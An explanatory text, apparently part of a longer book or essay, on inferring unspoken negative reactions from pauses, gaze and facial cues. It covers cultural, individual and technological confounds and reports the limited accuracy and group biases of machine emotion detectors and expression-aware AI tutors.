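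But this listener mostly looks away and pauses when stopping to think. Suppose a pause accompanies 10 of the 12 looks away that go with a negative reaction, and 12 of the 16 that don't. The two cues then occur together 22 times, 10 of them with a negative reaction. The real chance of a negative reaction when both occur is therefore 45%, hardly more than the 43% after a look away alone.

The correct calculation uses the second cue's likelihood ratio *among cases where the first cue is already present*:

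**posterior odds = prior odds × LR(look away) × LR(pause, given a look away)**

Here the last term is 10/12 divided by 12/16, or about 1.1 instead of 3, so the pause adds almost no evidence once the observer has seen the listener look away.

The mistake gets worse with every extra cue. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which each cue has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, but all the cues always occur together because they have the same cause.

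| Cues noticed | Chance of a negative reaction if the observer counts them as independent | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% |
| 4 | 95% | 43% |

An observer who notices four cues and feels 95% sure of a negative reaction expects to be wrong 5 times in 100, but will be wrong 57 times, because all four cues came from one moment of the partner's thinking and the observer counted each as separate evidence.

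The same thing can happen with the measured cues to a dispreferred answer. If 10% of answers are dispreferred, a look away at the start of the answer raises the chance to 24%. If the answer also begins late, with an in-breath and an "um", multiplying all four likelihood ratios gives 89%. This is probably far too high, because in-breaths and gap length did not significantly improve on gaze alone in Kendrick and Holler's recordings. With only 184 answers, the researchers could have missed a modest improvement, but the extra cues are very unlikely to add as much as their separate likelihood ratios imply.

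Cues add more information when they have different causes. If the colleague says "sure" after a pause and then asks around the next morning for someone to swap with, the request adds evidence because it doesn't come from the same moment of thought as the pause. Some cues, such as the smile, lowered head and averted gaze of embarrassment, are also more informative together than separately. An observer therefore can't work out how informative a combination is from each cue alone, and has to know how often the cues occur together, both with and without a negative reaction.

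### Training and confidence

Training can improve people's scores on tests of recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues. In 2012, Danielle Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues pooled the results of training studies and found that practice and feedback worked better than instruction alone. It is less clear whether training helps people guess what someone is thinking and feeling during a conversation. Few methods have worked, but feedback that tells people what the other person reported thinking and feeling may help.

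People rarely get this kind of feedback in everyday life. The colleague is unlikely to explain on Monday what the pause meant, so the person who asked may misread similar pauses for years without finding out.

A high score on a test may not predict accuracy in conversation either. Pradhan and colleagues studied 50 pairs of people who were already close and 52 pairs of strangers. In both groups, people who read their partner accurately tended to be read accurately in return. But people's accuracy with their partner was unrelated to their score on a test that involved no interaction. They suggest that empathic accuracy may depend on the particular conversation as much as on the person. If so, someone who reads one colleague well has limited grounds for trusting their reading of the next.

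People are also poor judges of their own ability to read others. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld found that people's ratings of how well they understand others explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores on tests of that ability. Confidence in a particular judgment may be no better a guide to accuracy, at least when people are trying to spot lies. In a 1997 meta-analysis, Bella DePaulo and colleagues found an average correlation of .04 between how sure people were and whether they were right.

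## Adjusting for the person, the culture and the setting

The colleague who looked toward the window before saying "sure" may look there before saying almost anything. If so, the look is very weak evidence of reluctance, whatever it might suggest about someone else. The one-second pause may also be ordinary if the colleague was answering in a second language or over a bad video link.

Differences between people, cultures and settings can change how people show negative reactions, how observers read them, or both. An observer who doesn't adjust for these differences will miss reactions that don't show in the expected way and mistake some ordinary behaviour for displeasure.

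### A person's usual behaviour

The table describes two invented people, who each react badly to one request in five.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away when reacting badly | 90% | 40% |
| Looks away otherwise | 75% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a look away | 1.2 | 8 |
| Chance of a negative reaction after a look away | 23% | 67% |

Ana looks away from unwelcome requests more often than Ben does, but her looking away is much weaker evidence of a negative reaction, because she also looks away most of the time when she is content. An observer who pooled equal numbers of requests to each of them would get a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and a 29% chance of a negative reaction when either looks away, which is too high for Ana and far too low for Ben.

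A record of how someone behaves when nothing is wrong is a baseline. An observer can set one like this:

1. Choose one or two cues that are easy to count or time, such as looking away before an answer.
2. Watch for them when the person answers questions that are unlikely to bother anyone but resemble the one that matters. Before bringing up Saturday, the speaker could notice how the colleague responds to a request to pass on a message.
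3. Note the range as well as the average. A one-second pause is unremarkable in someone whose easy answers take anything from no time to a second and a half.
4. After the question that matters, look for behaviour outside that range, and see whether it returns to normal when the topic changes.

Small talk is a poor baseline for a person's behavior in a serious interview. In 2014, Sarah Ewens, Aldert Vrij and colleagues found that both truth-tellers and liars behaved differently during small talk than during the interview that followed. An interviewer who compared the two could mistake a response to the seriousness of the interview for a response to a particular question.

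Even a good baseline supplies only one of the two rates in the likelihood ratio: the false-alarm rate, which is how often the colleague looks away when content. To learn the hit rate, the observer would need occasions when the colleague later admitted to being annoyed. Also, if the colleague has disliked the speaker from the start, the baseline will include signs of that dislike, and they will look normal.

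A first meeting is usually too short to establish a person's baseline. If someone looks away before 3 of 10 easy answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). After 60 of 200 answers, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%, but few first meetings last that long. People also behave differently with different partners. In recordings from *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023), one student left more gaps of over two seconds with a friend than with a stranger. Watching a colleague joke with friends therefore doesn't give a manager a baseline for how that colleague talks to managers. Without a usable baseline, the observer has only the averages for people in general, and one glance shouldn't move their estimate far from the base rate.

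### The pace of answers in different languages

Travellers and anthropologists have described some peoples as very slow to answer and others as quick. Tanya Stivers and colleagues tested these impressions in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) by timing answers to yes/no questions in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to Japanese and English. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the overall average gap as 208 milliseconds, and the averages for individual languages range from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. In every language, answers that confirmed what the question suggested came sooner than answers that didn't.

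An average Danish answer comes nearly half a second later than an average Japanese one. Stivers and colleagues suspect that people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference of this size feels dramatic. Someone used to Japanese timing might therefore mistake a willing Dane's normal pause for reluctance, while someone used to Danish timing could miss a Japanese speaker's hesitation.

Knowing the average for a language is still little help in judging one pause. In Templeton and colleagues' recordings, made at an American university, the gaps between turns had a standard deviation of 598 milliseconds, which is more than the difference between the Danish and Japanese averages. However, the recordings included every kind of turn, while those averages cover only answers to yes/no questions.

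The averages also vary between studies. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* collects figures for English that range from 236 to 480 milliseconds, partly because the researchers used different methods. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. Conversation in Garrwa may be slower than in any of the ten languages, with an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in one set of 62 exchanges, but *Expanded transition spaces* advises caution about that comparison too.

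In *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011) tested whether speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese, each in their home country, judge the same silence in the same way. As in Roberts's 2006 experiment, listeners heard phone calls in which one friend agreed to a request or with an opinion after a silence of up to 1,200 milliseconds. Ratings of willingness and agreement fell with longer silences in all three languages, even though Italian speakers take on average about 300 milliseconds longer to answer than Japanese speakers. The three groups also differed in their average ratings, which the researchers attribute to different expectations about agreement. A lukewarm rating may therefore mean different things in different groups.

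Knowledge of a culture can itself cause errors. Specialists in Chinese often treat "zaishuo", roughly "let's talk about it later", as a polite refusal. But in *Silence Also Speaks* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), Mandarin speakers who judged recorded replies to requests did not take "zaishuo" as a sign of a negative attitude. A visitor who had learned the specialists' reading would infer refusals that local listeners don't. The timing of a reply affected judgments most when the reply was "okay" and least when it was "zaishuo".

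### Display rules and eye contact

The classic evidence for cultural display rules comes from a 1972 study by Wallace Friesen, a colleague of Ekman's. Japanese and American students watched stressful films, and their faces were similar when they watched alone. With an experimenter present, the Japanese students more often covered negative expressions with smiles. Ekman took this as evidence that people share a set of expressions, which their cultures teach them to manage. Fridlund would say that the students were being polite to the experimenter and weren't hiding anything with their smiles.

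Whichever side of that argument is right, people show displeasure less often where manners require them to look pleasant, so an outsider will miss more of it. An outsider who learns of this rule may then overcorrect and read displeasure into genuine smiles.

Norms of eye contact affect both where people look and how others interpret it. In 2006, Anjanie McCarthy, Kang Lee and colleagues compared where people looked while answering questions. When they had to think, Canadians and Trinidadians tended to look up and Japanese participants to look down. When they already knew the answer, Trinidadians made the most eye contact and Japanese participants the least. The Dutch viewers in Emmendorfer and Holler's study took a downward look as a sign that "no" was coming, so they might well have wrongly expected a "no" from a Japanese speaker who was only thinking.

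A steady gaze can also mislead. Hironori Akechi, Atsushi Senju and colleagues reported in 2013 that Japanese participants rated a face looking straight at them as angrier and less approachable than Finnish participants did. Both groups were judging a direct gaze, so they differed only in how they interpreted it. A Finn who keeps eye contact to show interest could therefore seem annoyed to a Japanese partner.

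### Answering in a second language

People often need longer to put an answer together in a language they are still learning. In *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution* (2023), Theresa Matzinger and colleagues tested whether listeners allow for this. According to *Length of speech pauses signals speakers' willingness to do others a favor* (2023), 100 Polish listeners heard short exchanges in which the answer came after 0.2 or 1.2 seconds. In one exchange, a tired person asks for a black coffee and the other person agrees to make it. The person answering was either a native Polish speaker or a Chinese learner of Polish with a distinct accent.

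The longer pause made native speakers seem less willing to do the favour but did not affect how willing the learners seemed. Matzinger, Pleyer and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *A cross-cultural approach to cognitive state attribution based on inter-turn speech pauses*, which reversed the roles by having 100 Chinese listeners judge native Chinese speakers and Polish learners of Chinese.

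Listeners made no such allowance for questions of fact, such as which vegetable was the first to grow in space. After a long pause, they judged both native speakers and learners to be less knowledgeable and less confident. Matzinger suggests that requests matter more socially because the replies show whether someone will cooperate. That may be why listeners judge those replies more carefully. But learners have to build a sentence in either case, so if listeners were simply allowing for the time it takes to speak a foreign language, they should have done so for both.

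The allowance reduces false alarms about learners who are willing but slow. But ignoring their pauses entirely, as these listeners did, means missing some learners who are reluctant. The experiments can't show how often either error occurs, because the speakers were reading from a script and didn't actually have to make coffee. Comparing a pause with the learner's usual delay on easy questions is better than ignoring it or judging it by a native speaker's timing. If the colleague usually takes a second to answer easy questions in English, a second before "sure" is normal, but three seconds may not be.

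Pronunciation misunderstandings can also give second-language speakers an extra reason to react badly. In *The Social Costs in Communication Hiccups Between Native and Nonnative Speakers* (Au, Kwok and colleagues, 2017), 90 students in Hong Kong telephoned an American to promote a toy bear cub. The researchers knew that many of the students would pronounce "cub" like "cup". The American interrupted half of the students twice to ask which word they meant. He interrupted the rest to ask about the product, for instance whether it was safe for young children. The students rated their mood before and after the call so that the researchers could measure how each student's mood changed.

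The students whose pronunciation he had questioned felt more anxious and embarrassed, and liked the American less. Raters who heard only his muffled tone also thought he sounded more unpleasant when asking about the word, but the researchers controlled for this. An observer who noticed the embarrassment would have detected a real negative reaction, but would have been wrong to attribute it to the question about bears rather than to having to say "cub" again.

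### Autistic speakers and listeners

Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and called this the "double empathy problem". Researchers had long attributed awkward conversations between the two groups to autistic people's difficulty in reading others.

Part of the difference is in how people show that they are listening. In *Comparing Frequency of Listener Responses Between Adolescents with and Without ASD*, Matthewman, Zane and Grossman (2021) had 20 autistic and 23 non-autistic young people interview a research assistant about topics such as holidays. While listening to the answers, the autistic participants gave fewer nods, "mm-hm"s and other responses per minute. The paper cites earlier research in which non-autistic people often described autistic conversation partners as boring, rude or uninterested. Someone who expects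 regular nods will sometimes infer a negative reaction that isn't there when a listener rarely nods.

The same behaviour can have opposite meanings in different pairs of people. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, more mutual gaze and more backchannels go with better rapport when neither person is autistic, but with worse rapport when both are.

Autistic and non-autistic people also differ in their facial expressions. Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record nearly 5,000 expressions of anger, happiness and sadness. Autistic adults relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows to show anger than non-autistic adults did. If people show anger in conversation the same way they do when a researcher asks them to, a non-autistic observer who watches the eyebrows would tend to miss an autistic person's anger.

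There is evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* describes an experiment in which participants watched animated shapes whose movements came from autistic or non-autistic people, and tried to identify the mental states the movements represented. Non-autistic participants did better when the movements came from other non-autistic people. *Do you feel me?* cites a study in which non-autistic observers had more trouble recognizing emotions in photographs of autistic people than of non-autistic people.

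Autistic people may not read each other easily either, since autistic observers in the photograph study were as poor as non-autistic observers at recognizing autistic expressions. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) found in a survey that both groups believe they are better at reading their own, but people's opinions of their own skill at this are a poor guide to their accuracy.

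Knowing whether a partner is autistic seems to help. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Edinburgh Neuroscience, 2025) describes research with 311 people, led by Catherine Crompton. Pairs of one autistic and one non-autistic person had lower rapport, and people who knew whether their partner was autistic had better rapport than those who didn't. Better rapport doesn't mean that people read each other more accurately, but someone who knows why their partner isn't nodding has less reason to take offence.

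### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, a symptom called facial masking, and can make the voice quieter and flatter. The person may still feel emotions as strongly as before. Observers will miss annoyance that no longer shows, and may also mistake a still face for a sign of boredom or coldness.

In 2004, Linda Tickle-Degnen and Kathleen Doyle Lyons showed health practitioners short clips of patients with Parkinson's. The degree of masking, or reduced facial expression, influenced even experienced practitioners' impressions of the patients' personalities.

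A baseline helps with only one of the two errors. It can stop a friend from worrying about a blank expression that is always there, but it doesn't help the friend notice displeasure that the person's face doesn't show. The friend can still learn from what the person says, and may have to ask.

### Anxious and biased observers

Sometimes people read the same expression differently. In 1995, Eleanor Winton, David Clark and Robert Edelmann flashed neutral and negative faces at students for 60 milliseconds each. Students who greatly feared other people's disapproval called more of the faces negative, including the neutral ones. They therefore identified more of the negative faces correctly, but were no better than other students at telling negative faces from neutral ones.

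Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a relaxed observer flags 60% of negative reactions to requests and mistakenly flags 20% of other reactions, while an anxious observer flags 80% and 50%. If a fifth of all reactions are negative, 43% of the relaxed observer's flags are correct, compared with 29% of the anxious observer's. The anxious observer misses fewer negative reactions, but each one they suspect is less likely to be real. An anxious person could therefore reasonably trust an impression that things went well more than an impression that they went badly.

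Observers also see anger more readily in some groups' faces. In a 2003 study, Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen showed White Americans short films of faces changing gradually from hostile to friendly. Participants with stronger implicit prejudice, measured by a reaction-time test, thought the hostility lasted longer on Black faces than on White ones. In another version, the faces became hostile, and these participants saw the hostility sooner on Black faces.

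The bias has also been found with videos other than those ambiguous laboratory films. In a 2020 study by Amy Halberstadt and colleagues, 178 trainee teachers in the United States identified emotions in videos of children's faces. They were more likely to mistake another emotion for anger when the child was Black. This error can lead a teacher to conclude wrongly that a pupil has taken a correction badly, and to treat the pupil unfairly as a result.

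Comparing a face with how it looked a minute earlier should cancel a constant bias. It would not have fully protected Hugenberg and Bodenhausen's participants, because they misjudged when the face had changed.

### Friends, strangers and bosses

Long silences are uncomfortable mainly between people who don't know each other. Templeton and colleagues recorded 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends talking for ten minutes about whatever they liked. Afterwards, each person watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt from moment to moment.

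Friends had more gaps of over two seconds in their conversations than strangers did. Strangers' sense of connection fell going into such a gap, while friends' rose, and it rose more when the gap was longer. Strangers also enjoyed a conversation less when it contained more long gaps. The researchers couldn't test this with friends, because nearly all of them had enjoyed their conversations.

Three raters then watched 100 clips of long gaps in speech without knowing that some of the pairs were friends. They still found the strangers' gaps more awkward, so the difference was visible. Friends laughed in more of their gaps, and the raters judged their laughter more genuine. Strangers were more likely to change the subject afterwards.

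Treating every long gap between friends as a bad sign would therefore produce false alarms. But these gaps were lulls in a chat, so the finding may not apply to delays in answering a request. A friend who goes quiet for two seconds after a joke may be enjoying it, but is probably hesitating if the same silence follows "Can you lend me £500?"

Differences in power mainly affect what people show, because a subordinate has more to lose by looking annoyed. In 1998, Marvin Hecht and Marianne LaFrance assigned people to positions of high, low or equal power in a conversation. Smiling correlated with positive feelings among people with high or equal power, but not among those with low power. A boss who relies on employees' smiles will miss a good deal of displeasure. If the colleague who asked about Saturday also writes the other's annual review, a cheerful "sure" is weaker evidence of willingness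 than it would be between equals, and unwelcome requests may also be more common.

### Delay on calls

A video link can manufacture a hesitation. The person who asks a question hears silence while the question travels out and while the answer travels back:

**perceived gap = real gap + delay out + delay back**

If a connection adds a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, an answer given after an ordinary 250 milliseconds arrives after 750. In Kendrick and Torreira's phone calls, answers that late were mostly dispreferred. Once the delay is long enough to make every answer late, lateness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

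Seuren, Wherton and colleagues (2021), in *Whose turn is it anyway?*, compared recordings from both ends of 25 medical video consultations in Britain. They found 130 cases in which one person tried to repair a silence that did not exist for the other. In one, a nurse asked a heart patient about his medication. He answered almost at once, but the delay was about 750 milliseconds each way, so she heard nothing for over a second and repeated the question, talking over his answer. She also misread his gaze, because she saw him turn to the screen just as she finished, as if he were about to speak, when he had turned as she began.

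In all but three of the 130 cases, the speaker responded as if the other person had failed to answer or take a turn, usually by repeating or clarifying something. In the other three, people blamed the technology, but none of them thought of delay. One patient concluded that the nurse couldn't hear him.

A delay on a call can also make the other person seem unpleasant. *Awkward pauses in online calls make us see people differently*, Katrin Schoenenberg's article in The Conversation, describes research in which people on calls with a 1.2-second delay rated their partner as less attentive, less friendly and less self-disciplined than people on calls without a delay did. Observers can therefore mistake the effects of a delay for boredom or reluctance.

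Glitches in a video call can also make people less confident in the person on screen. Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 77% of people who heard health advice on a smooth call felt confident about working with the professional, compared with 61% when the call had glitches. In 472 online parole hearings, 60% of prisoners got parole when the connection was good and 48% when it was disrupted. The parole data were observational, so prisoners with poor connections may have differed in other ways. The researchers think frozen faces and choppy movement make a person seem eerie, in addition to any effect of misread pauses.

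People who know each other's usual speed are more likely to recognize a delay as a technical fault, according to *Why are you so slow?* (Schoenenberg et al., 2014). Strangers can get some of this benefit by timing a few easy answers at the start. If "Can you hear me?" takes a second to get a "yes", a one-second pause before a later "sure" is probably due to the connection.

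## Detecting negative reactions by machine

If the Saturday request is made on a video call, a program analysing the recording can time the colleague's pause to within a few hundredths of a second and measure how far the brows moved. But whether the request was unwelcome still has to be inferred from those measurements, and people often go wrong at that step.

### From video to an alarm

Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, describe a fairly typical detector, which they built as the baseline for a competition. They had about 16 hours of recordings of 42 people talking to a social robot or a voice assistant, both of which sometimes interrupted people or failed to answer. The detector works in five steps:

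1. A program called OpenFace analyses the video, 30 frames a second. It estimates which action units are active, how strong they are, and where the head is and which way it faces. (OpenFace can also estimate gaze direction, which other detectors use.)
2. Another program measures the loudness, pitch and other qualities of the voice every 10 milliseconds. Speech software adds a transcript and a record of who is talking.
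3. The detector cuts all these measurements into three-second windows, starting a new one every half second.
4. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, gives each window a score. It has learned from windows that human coders labelled.
5. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Some detectors replace the random forest with a neural network that processes the frames in order, so it can learn from how an expression develops. In Hoque and colleagues' study, that development distinguished frustrated smiles from delighted ones.

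The competition's two tasks were to detect the robot's malfunctions and to detect users' attempts to correct the robot, for example by talking over it. The second task is closer to detecting negative reactions. On that task the baseline had an AUC of 0.70 and an accuracy of 97%, but only about 3% of windows contained an attempt to correct the robot, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate.

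Cao and colleagues also ran the detector on the test conversations as if they were live. It caught 29% of the attempts to correct the robot and raised 97 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve was correct. For malfunctions, it caught 40% and raised 163 false alarms, or nearly one a minute, since the test conversations probably lasted about three hours. These results may slightly overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds after seeing its results on the test recordings. Two teams beat the baseline on both tasks.

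### Models that take the recording itself

Multimodal models, which accept images and often sound as well as text, don't need anyone to choose the measurements. A developer can give such a model the recording and ask in words whether the listener seems annoyed. The model can also use what the people said, which helped human perceivers more than what they saw. But it is harder to find out which cue produced the answer, and a developer who wants an adjustable threshold has to ask the model for a score and set a cutoff.

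Developers often give the model only part of the recording. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) used one frame per turn because they judged full video too slow and expensive for live tutoring. A single frame can show a lowered brow, but not whether the person has just lowered it or it always looks that way.

### Janssens and colleagues' experiment

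In the competition, coders decided from the recordings when a user was trying to correct the robot. Janssens and colleagues set a harder test, in which the 40 users themselves pressed a button to report the robot's mistakes in 240 scripted conversations about recipes.

The researchers' detector cropped each video to the user's face and picked out the three moments with the most facial movement. In 20 videos that the researchers had marked by hand, this method found 30 of the 49 important moments. The detector then joined the three moments into a three-second clip, extracted visual features and passed them to a neural network. The researchers tried several kinds of features, including 52 measures of facial movement similar to action units.

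The best version had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 260 exchanges, and came from people who were not in the training set. With so few exchanges, chance could easily move the AUC by 0.08 in either direction. The detector may therefore have had a very slight ability to detect negative reactions, but not enough to be useful.

To test whether the method was at fault, Janssens and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 139 short clips from a GIF website, in which people looked either neutral or clearly confused. The AUC rose to 0.78. Accuracy was 69.7%, about the same as answering "confused" every time would have achieved, since 70% of the clips showed confusion. The AUC is better evidence that the model had learned something, although it comes from a test set of only about 28 clips.

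The researchers then asked 17 people to do the same task as the detector. Each watched the same 20 silent clips from the robot conversations. The users had marked six of these clips as containing a mistake. The table shows the average rater's answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Rater says "mistake" | Rater says "no mistake" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reported a mistake | 3 | 3 | 6 |
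| User reported no mistake | 5.7 | 8.3 | 14 |
| Total | 8.7 | 11.3 | 20 |

Raters were right 56% of the time. Always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70%, the same as the best rater. When raters reported a mistake, they were right 34% of the time (3 of 8.7), compared with a base rate of 30%.

The raters did not agree with one another either. Their chance-corrected agreement was −0.012, where 0 is the level expected by chance, so they were not all applying the same mistaken rule.

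Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The raters' results support this, because the raters watched the full clips and didn't depend on software to pick the right moments. But the sample was small, at twenty clips, and the raters had no sound and did not know how each user normally looked. Both the raters and the detector might have done better with the users' voices or a few minutes of each person's ordinary behaviour.

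### Why other studies report better results

*Comfortability Recognition from Visual Non-verbal Cues* (Lechuga Redondo, Sciutti and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that was right 75% of the time about whether someone was comfortable with a robot. The robot interviewed researchers for an online magazine, first complimenting them and later interrupting, ignoring and misunderstanding them. Recordings of 26 interviews were cut into three-second clips, and an annotator watched the clips without sound and rated how comfortable each person looked. Just under half of the clips counted as uncomfortable, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

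The 75% accuracy was measured on new clips of people who were also in the training data. When the researchers left a person out of training and tested the detector on that person, accuracy fell to 56.6% on average, ranging from 27% to 81% across individuals. Lechuga Redondo and colleagues think people express discomfort in their own ways, so a detector trained on 26 people can't be expected to recognize it in a stranger.

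Part of the drop may simply come from how the researchers divided the clips. They didn't separate them by person, so one clip could be in the training set and the next three seconds of the same interview in the test set. Head position and movement alone gave an accuracy of 72%. Head position in the frame may reveal who someone is and roughly which part of the interview they have reached, and the detector could have used this without learning much about discomfort.

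The labels also made the task easier, because an annotator who watches silent clips can only label discomfort that shows. The detector therefore learned to reproduce an outsider's impression, and the researchers never scored it on whether it missed people who were uncomfortable but looked fine. Janssens and colleagues did include such people in their scoring.

Several of the more successful robot studies involve physical tasks. Janssens and colleagues describe one by Trung and colleagues, in which a robot gave instructions for building with LEGO. A detector that used only head and shoulder movements reached an AUC of up to 0.66. The detector worked less well when the robot broke a social norm instead of malfunctioning, and with people it had not been trained on. Kontogiorgos and colleagues studied an assembly task with the same model of robot that Janssens and colleagues used, and got better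 results than Trung's from head movements, gaze and speech. In that study, outside observers spotted the robot's mistakes most reliably when the user looked confused.

A failure in a physical task usually prevents the person from carrying on. If a robot hands over the wrong part, the person has to stop, look at it and do something about it, whereas they can ignore a robot's irrelevant comment about a recipe.

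Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, tested a detector live while people built a bench and packed boxes with a robot arm. Of the 28 participants, half worked with a robot that used the detector and half with one that waited for them to report its errors. The detector found errors sooner, and people rated the robot with the detector more highly as a teammate. The detector used what people said as well as their faces, and it ignored any reaction that came when the arm hadn't moved in the last three seconds. If a reaction passed that check, the robot asked whether everything was all right before treating it as an error. Reactions to something other than the robot would therefore often have had no effect.

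### Newer tests with robots

Detection is harder outside the laboratory because people also react to things other than the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot sometimes failed to pick up the cup or did not put one under the machine. People laughed at 35% of its errors, but in 33% of the interactions they also laughed when no error was happening. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a reaction to an error usually takes up much less time than the rest of a five-minute interaction, so laughter was probably more frequent around errors. Still, a detector that treated laughter as a sign of error would have raised a false alarm in about a third of the interactions.

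Reactions also change when a robot keeps failing. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people looked for medical supplies with the help of a robotic hospital cart controlled by a hidden operator. They reported confusion, annoyance and frustration when the cart failed. Over repeated failures, confusion decreased and frustration increased, so a detector trained on people's first reactions might miss their later ones. People often reported surprise when the cart succeeded, so a detector that treated surprise as a sign of failure could mistake successes for failures.

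*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline results for two newer tasks that use ordinary webcam recordings. In the first, 45 people watched videos of robots and humans, most of which ended in failure, and the detector had to tell from a viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. In the second, 29 people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome. They predicted whether things would end well, and the detector had to work out each viewer's prediction. Three teams beat the baseline on at least one task.

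| Detector | Who or what decided the right answer | People in the test also in training? | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lechuga Redondo and colleagues | Outside annotator | Yes | 75% correct | About 50% |
| Same detector, new people | Outside annotator | No | 57% correct | About 50% |
| Cao and colleagues, attempts to correct the robot | Outside coders | No | AUC 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Parreira and colleagues, failure or no failure | Which video was playing | No | 50.4% (average of the two classes) | 50% |
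| Parreira and colleagues, viewer's prediction | The viewer | No | AUC 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Janssens and colleagues | The user | No | AUC 0.48 | 0.50 |

The two detectors that were scored against the person's own answer did little or no better than guessing. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the labels alone, but the result is what we would expect if outside observers mostly label reactions that are easy to see.

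People may also show less emotion when they talk to a machine. Nyman, Noromies and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, interviewed 75 students over a video link. For a third of them, the "interviewer" was a set of recorded clips, although the researchers had told everyone that the call was live. Emotion-recognition software detected less joy on those students' faces. Students showed more joy with a live interviewer who was restricted to the same six replies, so the limited script doesn't explain the difference. This finding about joy may not apply to annoyance.

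### Facial-expression software and its errors

Janssens and colleagues cite an accuracy of up to 96.8% for software that sorts faces into emotions such as "happy" and "angry". Such figures usually come from collections of clear, often posed expressions, and accuracy falls quickly elsewhere. Lechuga Redondo and colleagues describe a model by Rajan and colleagues that was right 99% of the time on one well-known collection, 80% on another and 56% on a third.

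Even 99% accuracy would only mean that the software almost always labeled expressions correctly. If angry people scowl about a quarter of the time, as Barrett estimated, software that recognized every scowl would still miss most of their anger.

Error rates can also differ between groups of people. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran two commercial programs, Face++ and Microsoft's, on photographs of 400 professional basketball players. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when both were smiling to the same degree. Nobody had recorded what the players felt, so the study couldn't measure error rates. But a threshold that produces few false alarms for white people could produce many more for Black people. This difference wouldn't show in an overall accuracy figure, especially if most of the people in the test were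 white.

*Why the face?* (2025) reports that error detection was 12–15% more accurate with models trained on 3D reconstructions of the face than with models trained directly on video frames. The system needs a calibration round first, which is inconvenient in a shop or a hallway.

### Describing a face to a language model

A developer can also combine the two approaches by measuring the face with ordinary software and describing it to a language model in words. Feng and colleagues did this with an AI tutor. Their software estimated the strength of several action units and turned these estimates into phrases such as "slightly knits eyebrows and moderately widens eyes", which they added to the tutor's prompt. Another version of the tutor received the video frame with the strongest expression.

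Human raters compared the tutors' replies without knowing which was which. For all three models tested, they judged replies more responsive to the student's face when the tutor had the description than when it had only text. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, the average preference for the described version was 0.35 for GPT-5.1, 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The frame with the strongest expression also worked better than a random frame. Raters did not find the explanations any less clear.

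However, a language model played the student, choosing its expressions from videos of people imitating expressions on a list. Because no real student was confused about chemistry, the experiment can't show whether the tutor understood what a student needed. It does show that current models will use a description of a face if they get one, and presumably they would also use a wrong or misleading one. If a student smiled in frustration, for example, the tutor would receive the description "strongly smiles".

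In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) connected a chatbot to FaceReader, a commercial program that estimates emotions from video. They averaged the program's output over time and added the resulting emotion labels to the chatbot's instructions so that it could adjust its tone. They tested the system with only five people, who found the conversations coherent, though the replies were sometimes wordy or included unsuitable suggestions.

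Giving a model the description "knits eyebrows" is safer than giving it the label "angry". With the description, the model can still consider that the person may be concentrating, and can check this against the conversation. The label provides only one interpretation, and averaging may already have removed a brief expression.

### How current assistants respond to unspoken cues

Companies have advertised assistants that respond to nonverbal cues since at least May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated its model GPT-4o commenting on one presenter's heavy breathing and describing another as looking happy. The company later said that ChatGPT's advanced voice mode picks up on cues such as how fast someone is talking. Neither the demonstration nor the statement shows how often the product picks up on such cues.

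*UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine video avatars on the same 216 clips of people talking. Human annotators had chosen clips in which the speaker seemed to need something they didn't say outright, such as sympathy, and had noted the cues. In one clip, a speaker describing the stress of quitting his job said "I'm dead", and the Tavus avatar asked whether he was joking.

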